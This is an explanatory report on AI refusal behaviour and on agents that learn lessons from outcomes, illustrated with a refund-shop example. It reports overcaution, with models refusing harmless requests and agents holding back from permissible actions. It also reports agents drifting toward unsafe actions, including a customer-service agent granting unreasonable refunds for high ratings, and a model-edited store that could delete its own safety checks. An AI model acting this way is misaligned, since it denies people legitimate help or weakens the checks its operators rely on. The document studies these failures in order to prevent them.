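The best evidence for safe completion comes from a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated the safe-completion model's answers safe 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. In OpenAI's automated grading, however, the safe-completion model scored slightly lower on safety for openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

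Safe-completion models also tended to fail less severely. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so training on safe completions may explain only part of the difference.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) makes a smaller change and needs no retraining. It steers refusals towards an explanation and a constructive alternative as the model writes them, without changing which requests the model refuses.

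Switching to another model helps when the first one refuses legitimate work. In *BioFirewall* (2026), models screened 100 harmless biological sequences and 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the harmless sequences and 57 of the stand-ins, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The operator should put the second model's output through the same checks so that switching doesn't bypass the policy.

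These refusals also distort a checker's measured accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to assess 71 of the 100 toxin stand-ins, so its detection rate covers only the other 29. An operator should record a judging model's refusal as "no verdict" and hand the draft over.

### Unwarranted refusals

Researchers measure unwarranted refusals with requests that look dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Two early test sets were XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024). In August 2026, Jordan ran these and other sets on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). The models now rarely refuse XSTest prompts, so that set no longer distinguishes them well. On FalseReject, a newer set, they refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of prompts. The true rates may be a little lower, because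 the automated judges sometimes counted as a refusal a reply that a human reader considered an answer.

Some refusals come from a separate classifier rather than from the model. On the hard part of OR-Bench, the provider's classifier produced 73.7% of Claude Opus 5's refusals. An operator who sees many unwarranted refusals should find out which component caused them, because changing the model's instructions may not affect a classifier.

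Refusal rates are higher in some specialist fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts with several levels of risk, and the models refused 30.2% of them. Including partial answers and missing replies raises the figure to 47.3%, so operators comparing models need to know what each figure counts. Some of these refusals were justified, but three models refused more than half of the prompts written to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate prompts and only 51.9% of the borderline ones, which suggests it was reacting to something other than risk.

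Agents also stop when they should act. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) gives models workplace scenarios and has them decide whether to go ahead with an action. They held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. About half of the scenarios were designed to provoke unnecessary caution, so models probably hold back wrongly less often in ordinary work.

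Customers can correct some unwarranted refusals if the message gives them enough information. If the shop refuses a refund after ten weeks, it should name the 30-day clause, give the purchase date it used, mention the exception for faulty goods and explain how to reach a person who can reverse the decision. The customer can then reply that the kettle is broken or that the date is wrong. The stated reason should come from the check that led to the refusal, because a model asked to explain a refusal afterwards may invent a reason. If details would help a fraudster, the shop can leave out the exact test and still explain how to appeal.

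### Whether refusal is the safe default

The argument for refusing when in doubt is that a refusal usually leaves things as they were, while a released mistake may be permanent. In Kotte's example, a model confidently copies the wrong medication from a doctor's note, and no later step catches the error. A customer who is refused unnecessarily can at least complain. In the refund example, a wrong refusal costs $5 and a wrong release costs $100, so if the shop knew nothing about a draft and had no staff available, it should refuse.

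Suh and colleagues, by contrast, consider a wrong block worse than a wrong pass for repetitive computer tasks, because people automate such work so that it runs without interruption. This view holds only if separate safeguards cover irreversible actions such as payments.

Wrong refusals can also cost more in total than wrong releases, even when each refusal costs little. If the shop's assistant made errors at the rates in *SteerBench-Work*, and 10% of its drafts were bad, 1,000 drafts would produce about 253 wrong refusals and one wrong release. At the shop's prices, the refusals would cost about $1,265 and the release $100. The shop would gain by making the assistant less cautious, unless a wrong release cost more than about $1,265 or the extra releases included many more bad drafts.

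A refusal can also break the policy. For example, turning away the customer with the broken kettle violates the clause on faulty goods. For payments, the safer default is to hold the money and pass the case to staff, as long as they answer quickly enough that the delay doesn't amount to a refusal.

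## Recording outcomes and writing lessons from them

If the shop wrongly refuses the kettle refund on Monday, nothing described so far would stop it from repeating the mistake on Tuesday. To improve without retraining the model, the system needs to record outcomes and draw lessons from them.

### What an outcome record holds

Suppose the search missed the clause on faulty goods, the assistant refused the refund, and the customer phoned to complain. The record might look like this:

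| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | $60 refund for a kettle bought ten weeks ago that no longer heats |
| Clauses retrieved | Clause 1 (30 days), version of 1 January |
| Draft | Message turning the customer down |
| Verdict | Complies with clause 1 |
| Release decision | Released without revision |
| Later correction | Staff paid the refund four days later under clause 2 |
| Source of the label | Member of staff |

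The list of clauses shows that the search caused the mistake, which a reviewer would otherwise probably blame on the checker. The version matters because a refund on day 20 can be right under one version of clause 1 and wrong under the next, and without it the two records would seem to contradict each other. The system should also keep rejected drafts, because staff need them to find false blocks. The last field lets the shop discard a source's labels if that source turns out to be unreliable.

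### Missing labels on refusals

When the shop pays a refund it shouldn't have, the money is missing from the accounts and somebody may notice. A wrong refusal usually leaves no such evidence, because nobody sees whether the payment would have been correct, and the customer may just shop elsewhere. Similarly, a bank never learns whether a loan applicant it turned down would have repaid.

Suppose the shop refuses 200 requests in a month and 40 of the refusals are wrong. If a quarter of the wrongly refused customers complain, the shop records 10 mistakes, an error rate of 5% instead of 20%. If the system also counts a refusal as correct when the customer doesn't complain, it stores the other 30 as examples of good work.

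The system should therefore label an uncontested refusal "unknown". To estimate the true error rate, staff can review a random sample of refusals. If they review 50 of the 200, they will find about 10 wrong ones. Complaints revealed just as many, but because this sample is random, the shop can conclude that about 20% of all its refusals are wrong. After repairing the search, the shop can also recover some labels by running old refusals through the system again and sending staff the ones where the verdict has changed.

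### Where the labels come from

| Source | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Whether the task was done, such as the right amount refunded | Few requests have a known correct result |
| User report | Wrong refusals and underpayments | Customers rarely report mistakes in their favour |
| Human review | Task success and compliance, including unclear clauses | Takes staff time, and reviewers make mistakes |
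| Model's own judgement | Some verdict on every case, immediately | The judge may share the drafting model's errors |

The sources can disagree about a single case. A customer who gets $60 on her new debit card will report no problem, even though the payment broke the fourth clause. A system that learns only from user reports, as LiSA does, would need another source to catch that violation.

A model's own judgement is the easiest outcome label to get, but it is often wrong. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether an agent had completed shopping tasks on a website, and it was right 72.7% of the time. They then simulated judges of different accuracy by randomly replacing correct labels with wrong ones. The agent's success rate was about the same with judges 70% to 90% accurate, and highest with perfect labels.

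This is encouraging, but repeated errors are harder to tolerate than random ones. A judge that misreads the faulty-goods clause will mislabel every case the clause covers, and all the resulting lessons will contain the same mistake.

### Three refusals and a wrong lesson

Three customers ask for refunds 34, 41 and 52 days after purchase. Their products all work, and the shop correctly refuses each request. A model that reads the three records might write the lesson "Refuse refunds after 30 days".

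The lesson fits every record but is wrong for faulty goods. When the kettle customer writes in after ten weeks, the system retrieves the lesson because her request resembles the other three, and it refuses her. If she doesn't complain, the system may store her case as a fourth refusal that supports the lesson.

More records of refusals for working products would make the lesson look better supported without testing it on a faulty product. A better lesson would cite the clauses and limit its scope: "Before refusing under clause 1, ask whether the product is faulty, because clause 2 then allows 12 months." To write that, the model needs the full clauses alongside the records, or a correction like the one from staff.

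### From whole cases to general strategies

Instead of writing lessons, a system can store whole cases and show the model the most similar ones as examples. Class-RAG does this with its library of labelled prompts. A whole case preserves every detail, but it is long, and the model has to infer which details mattered. In the three refusals, for example, it might not detect that all the products worked.

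*Reflexion* keeps written notes on failed attempts. Li, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, class it among the methods that use the correct answers to identify which attempts failed. An operator doesn't have those answers for live requests.

ReasoningBank, which Ouyang and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, works without them. For each task it goes through these steps:

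1. It finds the most similar past task by embedding search and adds the lessons from that task to the agent's prompt.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. The same model judges whether the attempt succeeded.
4. After a success, the model writes down why the approach worked. After a failure, it writes down the cause and how to prevent it. It writes at most three lessons, which should not depend on a particular website or request.
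5. The system adds the lessons to its store without merging or deleting any.

Ouyang and colleagues tested this on 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of jobs on websites such as shops and forums. The agents started with an empty store and worked through the tasks one after another.

| Stored material | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.5% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
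| Whole successful cases | 42.1% | 47.7% | 42.6% |
| Step-by-step routines from successes | 44.1% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| ReasoningBank's lessons | 48.8% | 53.9% | 46.3% |

Learning from failures contributed part of the gain. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 46.5% of the time with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Adding failures to the step-by-step routines lowered their score from 44.4% to 42.2%, so a system needs to explain a failure before it can use it. These are older models, and the lessons concern how to complete tasks on a website, not what a company's rules mean.

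Li and colleagues store each mistake beside its correction, in what they call a contrastive reflection memory. They first collect training questions that a model gets wrong on every attempt. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, explains the error, writes a corrected answer and states a general principle. It also shortens the wrong answer to make the error easy to see. The system discards any entry whose correction is wrong. For the shop, an entry might pair the refusal of the kettle refund with the correct payment.

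Adding relevant pairs of wrong and right answers to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 61.2% to 66.0%. Using only examples of correct answers raised it to 65.0%, one point less. The pairs had to be relevant, because a fixed set lowered accuracy to 60.3%, even with explanations.

In a second version, the model answers first, then writes a new answer from scratch if the first one is wrong. This version scored 76.9%, compared with 70.7% for three rounds of *Reflexion*. The test behind both figures used the correct answers to decide which drafts to replace, so an operator should expect lower scores.

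### PolicyBank: lessons about what a clause means

Sometimes the agent follows the written policy and is still wrong, because the operator meant something else. The retail rules in τ-bench allow a customer to exchange an item only for a different option of the same product. An agent that follows this literally will refuse to replace a broken chair with an identical one. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference between the written rule and the intended one a policy gap.

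PolicyBank first uses a language model to turn the policy into entries, each covering one use of one tool, such as cancelling a booking that has insurance. An entry states when it applies, what the agent must verify, who is eligible and what to do. It also has a field for insights from experience. During a conversation, the agent reads a list of entry titles and fetches the ones it needs.

After each task, a second model reads the conversation and a trusted tester's feedback. It then adds an entry to the store, revises an existing one or makes no change. Its instructions describe common kinds of policy gap, so that it checks whether the policy's wording caused a failure before attributing it to the agent.

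Choi and colleagues found ten τ-bench tasks affected by four policy gaps and wrote three variations of each. The agent attempted the variations immediately after the original task and the feedback on it. In the table, the first figure is the success rate in a single trial and the second is the share of variations on which all four trials succeeded.

| Tasks and agent | No lessons | ReasoningBank | PolicyBank |
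|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemini 3 Pro | 1% / 0% | 23% / 10% | 74% / 48% |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% / 9% | 45% / 16% | 72% / 40% |
| Retail, Gemini 3 Pro | 31% / 0% | 64% / 24% | 83% / 55% |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% / 22% | 45% / 28% | 78% / 67% |

On the original benchmark tasks, PolicyBank did about as well as ReasoningBank, so its advantage is specific to unclear or mistaken rules.

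Much of that advantage depends on the tester's explanation. With only a pass or fail after each task, Gemini's single-trial success on the airline variations was 31%, and it did not succeed in all four trials of any task. When the tester also described the action the agent should have taken, single-trial success was 74% and four-trial success was 48%. With clarifications the researchers wrote themselves, the rates were 90% and 87%. The shop should therefore have staff who reverse a refusal record the correct action and the reason for it.

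Lessons about what a policy means can also be too broad. One airline clause says that travel insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons. After feedback on one task, PolicyBank broadened its entry on this clause to cover other reasons, and the agent then allowed a voluntary cancellation that it should have refused. The next revision separated unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. Choi and colleagues consider this distinction the true requirement, but their written clarification accepts any reason the customer gives, which suggests that people who know the intended rule can state it in more than one way.

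The test covers only four gaps, and the agent had just received correct feedback on each. In all four, the benchmark's expected answers contradict its written rules. Other researchers have treated those answers as errors and corrected them.

### Checking a lesson before storing it

A model may defend its own mistake when it reflects on a case. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, call the result a self-confirmation trap, in which a stored lesson recommends the same error the agent made. In their example, an agent tries to pay for a booking change with a travel certificate, which the rules prohibit. When the payment fails, the agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again.

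The Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV) method divides the work among three models. Two models each attempt the task twice, and the third compares the four attempts and proposes one to three lessons. The first two then review each proposed lesson separately, and the system stores it only if both accept it. None of the models has access to the correct answers.

Zhu and colleagues built lessons from half of the τ²-bench tasks and tested them on the other half. Human annotators also examined lessons from retail tasks with at least one failed attempt and counted how many were traps.

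| Method | Traps among stored lessons | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | – | 76.4% |
| One model reflects on its own attempt | 22% | 76.5% |
| ReasoningBank | 16% | 77.9% |
| ReasoningBank, comparing four attempts | 11% | 81.1% |
| EDV | 5% | 85.1% |

Simple self-reflection barely helped on new tasks. The better methods compare several attempts, which gives the model evidence that a single attempt can't provide.

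Wrong lessons hurt the agent's performance. In selected cases where the agent had retrieved a wrong lesson, it repeated the error in 50% of runs and completed the task in 40%. With the lesson removed, it repeated the error in 30% of runs and completed the task in 55%. With the lesson corrected, the figures were 20% and 65%. Operators should therefore try to correct a bad lesson before deleting it.

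In a fixed set of proposed lessons, 80% were correct. Keeping only the lessons that both reviewers approved raised that share to 96.5%. This rule stopped 88% of the wrong lessons but also 18% of the correct ones. Alone, the reviewers stopped 60% and 68% of the wrong lessons. If they made mistakes independently, together they would stop about 87% (1 − 0.40 × 0.32), close to the actual 88%.

The reviewers' independence may not last. Zhu and colleagues warn that their review prompt puts the policy and earlier lessons in the same field, so a reviewer can mistake an old error for a rule. Both reviewers would then approve new lessons that agree with the error. The reviewers also attempted the task themselves and may keep their original misunderstanding. A simple fix for the first problem is to put the policy in its own field and either leave out the earlier lessons or mark them as unverified.

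The review step improved the lessons more than it improved the agent's performance. On retail tasks the agents had seen before, it raised EDV's success rate by 1.5 points. Adding a similar review to the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank raised its success rate by only 0.4 points.

EDV's reviewers judge a lesson from existing evidence without trying it out. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *NLPG*, do test their updates. Their "natural-language policy gradients" use "policy" for an agent's own working instructions, and the "gradient" is a written correction, with no calculus involved. When a task fails, a language model works backwards through the agent's steps, such as searching and answering, to find the one responsible. It then writes a correction for that step alone. The system ranks each correction by

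(runs that support it / runs evaluated for that step) × failure weight × confidence

where the failure weight is 1 for a failed run and the confidence is the model's own estimate that the correction is reusable. If 6 of 40 runs support a correction and the confidence is 0.8, the score is 0.12. The system adopts the new set of instructions only if it improves results on held-out tasks without making too many others worse.

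In the kettle case, this method should trace the failure to the search, which missed the clause on faulty goods. The correction would then change how the system searches and leave the refusal rule unchanged. The held-out test could also catch the lesson "Refuse refunds after 30 days", but only if the test set includes cases with faulty products.

With the small model Qwen3-8B, the method averaged 59.0 on three benchmarks of question answering, instruction following and fact checking. GEPA, which improves an agent by rewriting its prompts, averaged 51.1. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the method averaged 63.3 and a stronger version of GEPA averaged 59.4. None of these benchmarks tests compliance with a company's rules.

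### Why lessons rank below the policy

PolicyBank and EDV drew conflicting lessons from the same kind of airline rule. The rule allows compensation for a delayed flight if the customer complains and wants to change or cancel the booking. PolicyBank learned from its tester to offer compensation whether or not the customer wants to change or cancel. One of EDV's stored lessons limits compensation to customers who agree to do so. EDV's version is closer to the rule's text, but PolicyBank's matches the benchmark's expected answers, and only the airline could say which it wants.

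A lesson should rank below the policy because someone with authority over the shop's money approved the policy's clauses, while a lesson may come from one model's reading of three refusals, or from a customer who reported a correct refusal as a mistake. The system can use a lesson to decide which clause to look up, what to ask the customer or how to read an unclear phrase. A lesson should never override what a clause permits or forbids. The checker should receive lessons in a separate field from the policy, and compiled checks should not use them.

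This ranking would lose some of PolicyBank's gains, which come partly from lessons that contradict the written rules. Under a strict ranking, the agent would keep refusing to replace the broken chair with an identical one until somebody changed the clause. But Choi and colleagues argue that editing the text is easier than finding which clause is wrong and how to fix it. The system can find the clause and a fix, then send the lesson to the policy's owner as a proposed amendment. Until the owner decides, staff can handle the affected requests.

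Each lesson should also cite the clause it interprets, including the version. A reviewer can then compare the lesson with the clause, and would see that "Refuse refunds after 30 days" cites clause 1 but omits the exception in clause 2. If the shop later changes clause 1, the system can find every lesson that cites it and suspend those lessons until someone checks them.

Citations are possible only if lessons remain separate pieces of text. In *Mem-π*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to write advice for each task, or none when advice wouldn't help. This raised an agent's average success rate on four benchmarks from 45.3% to 55.4%. However, what the model learned is stored in its weights, so an operator can't look up which clause a piece of advice is based on or remove a single bad lesson.

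## Consolidating and retiring lessons

ReasoningBank adds lessons to its store and never removes any. Its tests ended after a few hundred tasks, but a shop that used this method for a year could collect thousands of lessons, and many would be useless or wrong.

Suppose the refund assistant retrieves two lessons for each request. After ten complaints about faulty goods, the lesson store may hold ten versions of the advice to ask whether the product works. Both retrieved lessons can then be versions of this advice, so the model never receives the lesson about payment cards. Other lessons may contradict each other. For example, a case about a broken kettle may produce "Pay refunds after ten weeks", while one about a working toaster produces "Refuse refunds after seven weeks". Some lessons, like "Refuse refunds after 30 days", are too broad. If the shop cuts its return period to 14 days, the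 system will keep retrieving lessons that depend on the old limit.

### Editing the store without losing detail

The simplest way to consolidate stored lessons is to have a language model rewrite them. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a case where this lowered accuracy. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites all its notes after each task, on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps such as email. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached without notes. This happened once in a single run, so it doesn't show how often such collapses occur.

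The ACE method keeps each lesson as a separate item with an identifier and two counters, which record how many times the model marked the lesson helpful and how many times harmful. A model proposes new items, but ordinary code adds them to the store and removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, so no single step can wipe out the whole store.

Careful editing preserves lessons but can't make up for bad feedback. On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4% when it learned from tasks with known answers. Without the answers it still reached 57.2%, because the agent could see whether its code had run. Labelling terms in financial reports provides no such signal, and on that task learning during use without the answers lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%.

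*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of the same model to edit a store of safety checks, grouped by the kind of action they apply to. When a similar action comes up, one copy retrieves the checks and may revise them, merge them or add new ones. The other carries them out and deletes any that it considers redundant, wrong or likely to block a legitimate action. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AGrail let through 96% of harmless actions by an agent operating a computer and stopped every attack that used planted instructions.

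This method needs no labels from users, but each deletion depends on the model's judgment at that moment. If the model judged the shop's staff-approval check to be an obstacle to a legitimate refund, it could delete the check. An operator who uses this method should let the model delete only lessons, not the policy's own checks.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Memory*, train a model to manage the store. It can add an entry, revise one by creating a new version, or soft-delete one, which takes it out of use without erasing it. Other operations control what the agent currently has in its prompt, including one that brings back an earlier part of the same task. During training, one verifier scores each change to the memory and another scores the evidence and the final memory once the task is over. The credit for each change is

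credit = score for the change + score for the whole task − penalty for breaking a constraint

with each score measured relative to similar changes or to other attempts at the same task. A careless deletion therefore earns less than a sensible one, even if the task happened to succeed. Sun and colleagues report the best results on most measures across five benchmarks of long tasks. But both verifiers work only during training, so neither reviews a deletion once the system is in use. The shop would want such a review, because one lost lesson can affect many later refunds.

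### LiSA: broad and narrow lessons

LiSA, from Kim and colleagues, decides what to keep by counting evidence. It works with a guardrail that answers "allow" or "refuse". Users report mistakes along with the right answer, and at the end of each day the system rebuilds its store:

1. A strong language model turns the day's reports into at most three broad lessons, each with a recommended answer.
2. Code groups these with similar lessons from earlier days. It keeps the most typical wording in each group and adds up the cases for and against.
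3. Code also groups all the reported cases, old and new, by similarity. If a group contains both right answers, the system writes narrow lessons for each side, listing the details that differ.

One of their examples concerns telling other people about a lecture that a friend attended. This was appropriate when the event was a public lecture and inappropriate when it was a meeting of a radical fringe group, so LiSA stored a narrow lesson for each case. In the shop, one report might concern a broken kettle that the assistant wrongly refused to refund after ten weeks, and another a working toaster that it wrongly refunded after seven. The requests look alike but have opposite right answers, so LiSA would store a pair of lessons that direct the model to check whether the product works.

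The system rebuilds the store from all reports because a new report can show that an old lesson is redundant or too broad. If it only appended lessons, the store would fill with overlapping ones, and its contents would depend on the order in which reports arrived. Rebuilding is safer than Dynamic Cheatsheet's method because the original reports stay on file and no model rewrites the merged lessons. It also takes little compute, since only new reports go to the language model, at an average of about 2,700 tokens each.

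### The confidence gate

A lesson that has been right once out of once has a perfect record, but the record means very little. LiSA therefore gives each broad lesson a confidence score that depends on the amount of evidence as well as the success rate. With s supporting cases and c contradicting ones, the score is

confidence = 5% quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The Beta distribution describes how likely each possible accuracy is, given the evidence and assuming every accuracy from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. The true accuracy exceeds the 5% quantile with 95% probability. If there are no contradictions, the formula simplifies to 0.05^(1/(s+1)).

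| Supporting | Contradicting | Raw accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 0.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.57 |

The system shows a broad lesson to the guardrail only if the lesson's confidence is at least 0.55. Reaching that threshold takes five supporting cases if there are no contradictions, and seven if there is one.

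"Refuse refunds after 30 days", the wrong lesson drawn from the three correct refusals, has a confidence of 0.47 with those three supporting cases, so the gate holds it back. After the shop refuses two more refunds on working products, the confidence rises to 0.61 and the lesson goes into use, although nobody has tried it on a faulty product. If the kettle customer then complains and staff reverse the refusal, the confidence falls to 0.48 and the gate holds the lesson back. The gate stops lessons with little evidence, but it can still let through a lesson whose evidence is all of one kind.

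LiSA would not count those refusals, because users report only mistakes. It would learn about the kettle from the customer's complaint, and the narrow lessons would then warn the model that similar requests can have different answers. Narrow lessons bypass the gate because, Kim and colleagues argue, gating them would suppress this warning. The guardrail instead receives them with their counts and decides how much weight to give them. But one case on each side is enough to create a pair, so a single mislabelled report can produce a false exception.

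The cut-off of 0.55 is also low. The gate's proof guarantees only that the expected error rate of an accepted lesson is at most 50%, which is a weak guarantee for payments. A cut-off of 0.9 would require 28 supporting cases without a contradiction. An operator can set separate cut-offs for lessons that allow and lessons that refuse, so the shop could require more evidence before a lesson leads to a payment. Kim and colleagues offer this option but don't claim to have shown that it controls the two kinds of error.

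The counts are also less strict than the formula suggests. All of a day's reports form one group, and every report in the group with the same right answer counts as support for a new lesson, regardless of topic. If eight customers report wrong refusals on the same day for eight unrelated reasons, each "allow" lesson from that day starts with eight supporting cases and passes the gate immediately. The shop should count only cases to which the lesson applies.

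### How well LiSA works

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on two privacy benchmarks and on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents. The guardrail, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged 50 or 60 cases a day for five or ten days and learned from its mistakes at the end of each day. The table gives its macro-F1 on separate test cases after the last day, averaged over the three benchmarks and five runs. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "allow" and "refuse". In some runs, the researchers randomly flipped a share of the reported labels.

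| Method | Correct labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |
| LiSA without the gate | 0.959 | – | 0.854 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| Similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| No memory | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

When every label was correct, removing the gate barely changed LiSA's average score, and most of its lead came from the narrow lessons. LiSA scored 0.931 without those lessons. When a fifth of the labels were flipped, LiSA without the gate did no better than ReasoningBank, so its whole lead came from the gate. LiSA scored 0.883 with a gate that used raw accuracy instead of the Beta quantile.

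Wrong labels harm general lessons more than they harm stored cases, because one bad report can turn into a lesson that affects many later decisions. ReasoningBank fell below simple retrieval of similar cases when 20% of the labels were wrong. Even with correct labels, LiSA's score fell from 0.962 to 0.915 when Flash-Lite wrote the lessons instead of the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. An operator can afford a strong model to write lessons because the model runs only when there are new reports.

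The comparison is somewhat unfair to ReasoningBank, which normally learns from successes as well as failures. Here it received only mistakes, as LiSA did.

The test is a simulation in which the system receives a report of every mistake and no other feedback. In a real shop, customers report some wrong refusals but hardly any overpayments. Random flips are also easier to withstand than customers' errors, which mostly go one way. If five customers report correct refusals as mistakes because they want their money, a lesson in favour of paying can pass the gate with no contradictions. Staff should confirm a report before it counts as evidence.

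### When experience makes an agent less safe

Accumulated lessons can make an agent less safe even when each one is true and harmless. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on ordinary software bugs for three rounds and summarise its strategies. They then asked it to write malicious code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies in its prompt and 54.4% with them.

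Another of their experiments, similar to the refund shop, simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past conversations and customers' ratings. The agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, and the logs showed that it had come to associate refunds with good ratings. The test used only ten queries at each point, but it shows why an operator shouldn't treat customer satisfaction as evidence for a lesson about payments.

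Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same kind of decline with other agents, including ReasoningBank. The researchers had the agents learn only from harmless web tasks, then gave them harmful ones. As a control, they replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful browser tasks that succeeded.

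| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Claude's five-point rise alone could be chance, but all the models moved in the same direction, as did all seven that the researchers tested with a fixed store of lessons. The control makes it unlikely that longer prompts caused the decline. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of it to the lessons' content. Lessons from completed tasks describe how to proceed but rarely when to stop, so they push the agent towards acting. Retrieving more of them at once made the problem worse, and no model recovered its original safety as it gained experience.

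Storing lessons from refusals reduced the harm, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. Reminding the agent that its memories are only for reference helped a little. In the coding experiment, the reminder raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original rate.

Correcting memories can work better than warning the model about them. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models memory stores that mixed sound entries with misleading ones, such as advice that left out an important caveat. Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers to 76.9% of the questions. Safety instructions cut this to 49.1%, and adding a tool for correcting memories cut it to 20.4%. But on tasks that involved using software, the same steps lowered the rate only from 77.1% to 69.5%. People can also plant false lessons, so an operator should restrict who can add to the store and record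 where each lesson came from.

These experiments mostly tested what the agent did by itself. In the shop, compiled checks would still stop a payment to the wrong card, because they don't use lessons, but they wouldn't stop an agent that had become too willing to believe a product was faulty. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, warns that evidence of greater capability is not evidence of safety. The shop should therefore test each new version of its lesson store on requests the assistant must refuse, as well as on refunds it should pay.

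### Expiry, deletion and rollback

Once the system has suspended the lessons that cite a changed clause, someone has to decide what happens to each. Suppose the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 for purchases made from 1 June. The lesson to ask about faults before refusing a return still holds and needs only a new version number. The lesson that customers can return goods on day 20 now holds only for purchases made before June, so it needs a limit on the purchase date. By July, all those purchases are more than 30 days old, and the system can retire the lesson.

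Contradicting evidence alone would remove outdated lessons too slowly. A lesson with 40 supporting cases and no contradictions would stay above LiSA's cut-off until it had more than 20 contradictions. If only a quarter of the affected customers complained, the shop would make more than 80 wrong decisions before the lesson fell below the cut-off.

The operator can't rely on the model to notice an outdated lesson either. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough*, tested whether models could tell when to use, ignore, update or ask about stored information about a user. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 44.0% of the time and GPT-OSS 120B 54.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Describing the four situations in the prompt raised the figures to 53.1% and 59.8%. Newer models may do better, but code can compare version numbers and dates without making these errors.

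A system that rebuilds its store from past reports can recreate a deleted lesson at the next rebuild. After the change on 1 June, it therefore has to relabel the old reports under the new clause or restrict them to earlier purchases. The evidence counts should change as well, because a case decided under the 30-day rule is not evidence of whether a lesson is right under the 14-day rule.

A soft delete is usually best for a lesson that turned out to be wrong, because staff can inspect it later and restore it if the deletion was a mistake. It isn't enough when a customer has a legal right to have her data erased. The system then has to remove her record and any lesson that contains her details, and rebuild the other lessons that drew on her case. It can do this only if each lesson lists the records it was based on.

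Rollback means returning the whole lesson store to an earlier version. The shop needs it when refunds suddenly go wrong and nobody yet knows which lesson is responsible. In the experiment with the overgenerous agent, rollback would have restored the version from before the highly rated refund. The system should save a copy of the lesson store before each update, and each outcome record should list the version and the lessons the model received.

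Restoring the lesson store doesn't bring back money or reverse a refusal, but staff can use those entries in the records to find and review the decisions that used the faulty lessons. The shop should keep the outcome records from the bad period, because they still record what happened and may show which lesson caused the trouble. It should not use lessons from that period until someone has checked them.

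### Moving a lesson into the policy or the model

A lesson that has proved reliable over many cases may be too important to depend on retrieval. The shop could turn "ask whether the product is faulty before refusing under clause 1" into a compiled check that blocks any refusal under that clause unless the assistant has asked the customer about faults. The check would apply even when the search misses the lesson.

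A wrong rule would also apply every time, so the system shouldn't promote a lesson automatically just because its confidence score is high. The policy's owner should approve the wording, and the supporting cases should include both faulty and working products. Once the check is running, the system should retire the original lesson. Otherwise the shop has two copies of one rule, and somebody may later change only one.

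Training the model on a lesson suits habits that seldom change, such as asking about faults, but not dates and amounts, which the shop may change next month. Training on the system's own output also carries a safety risk. Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe after training on tasks they had generated themselves. Later safety training raised one such model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

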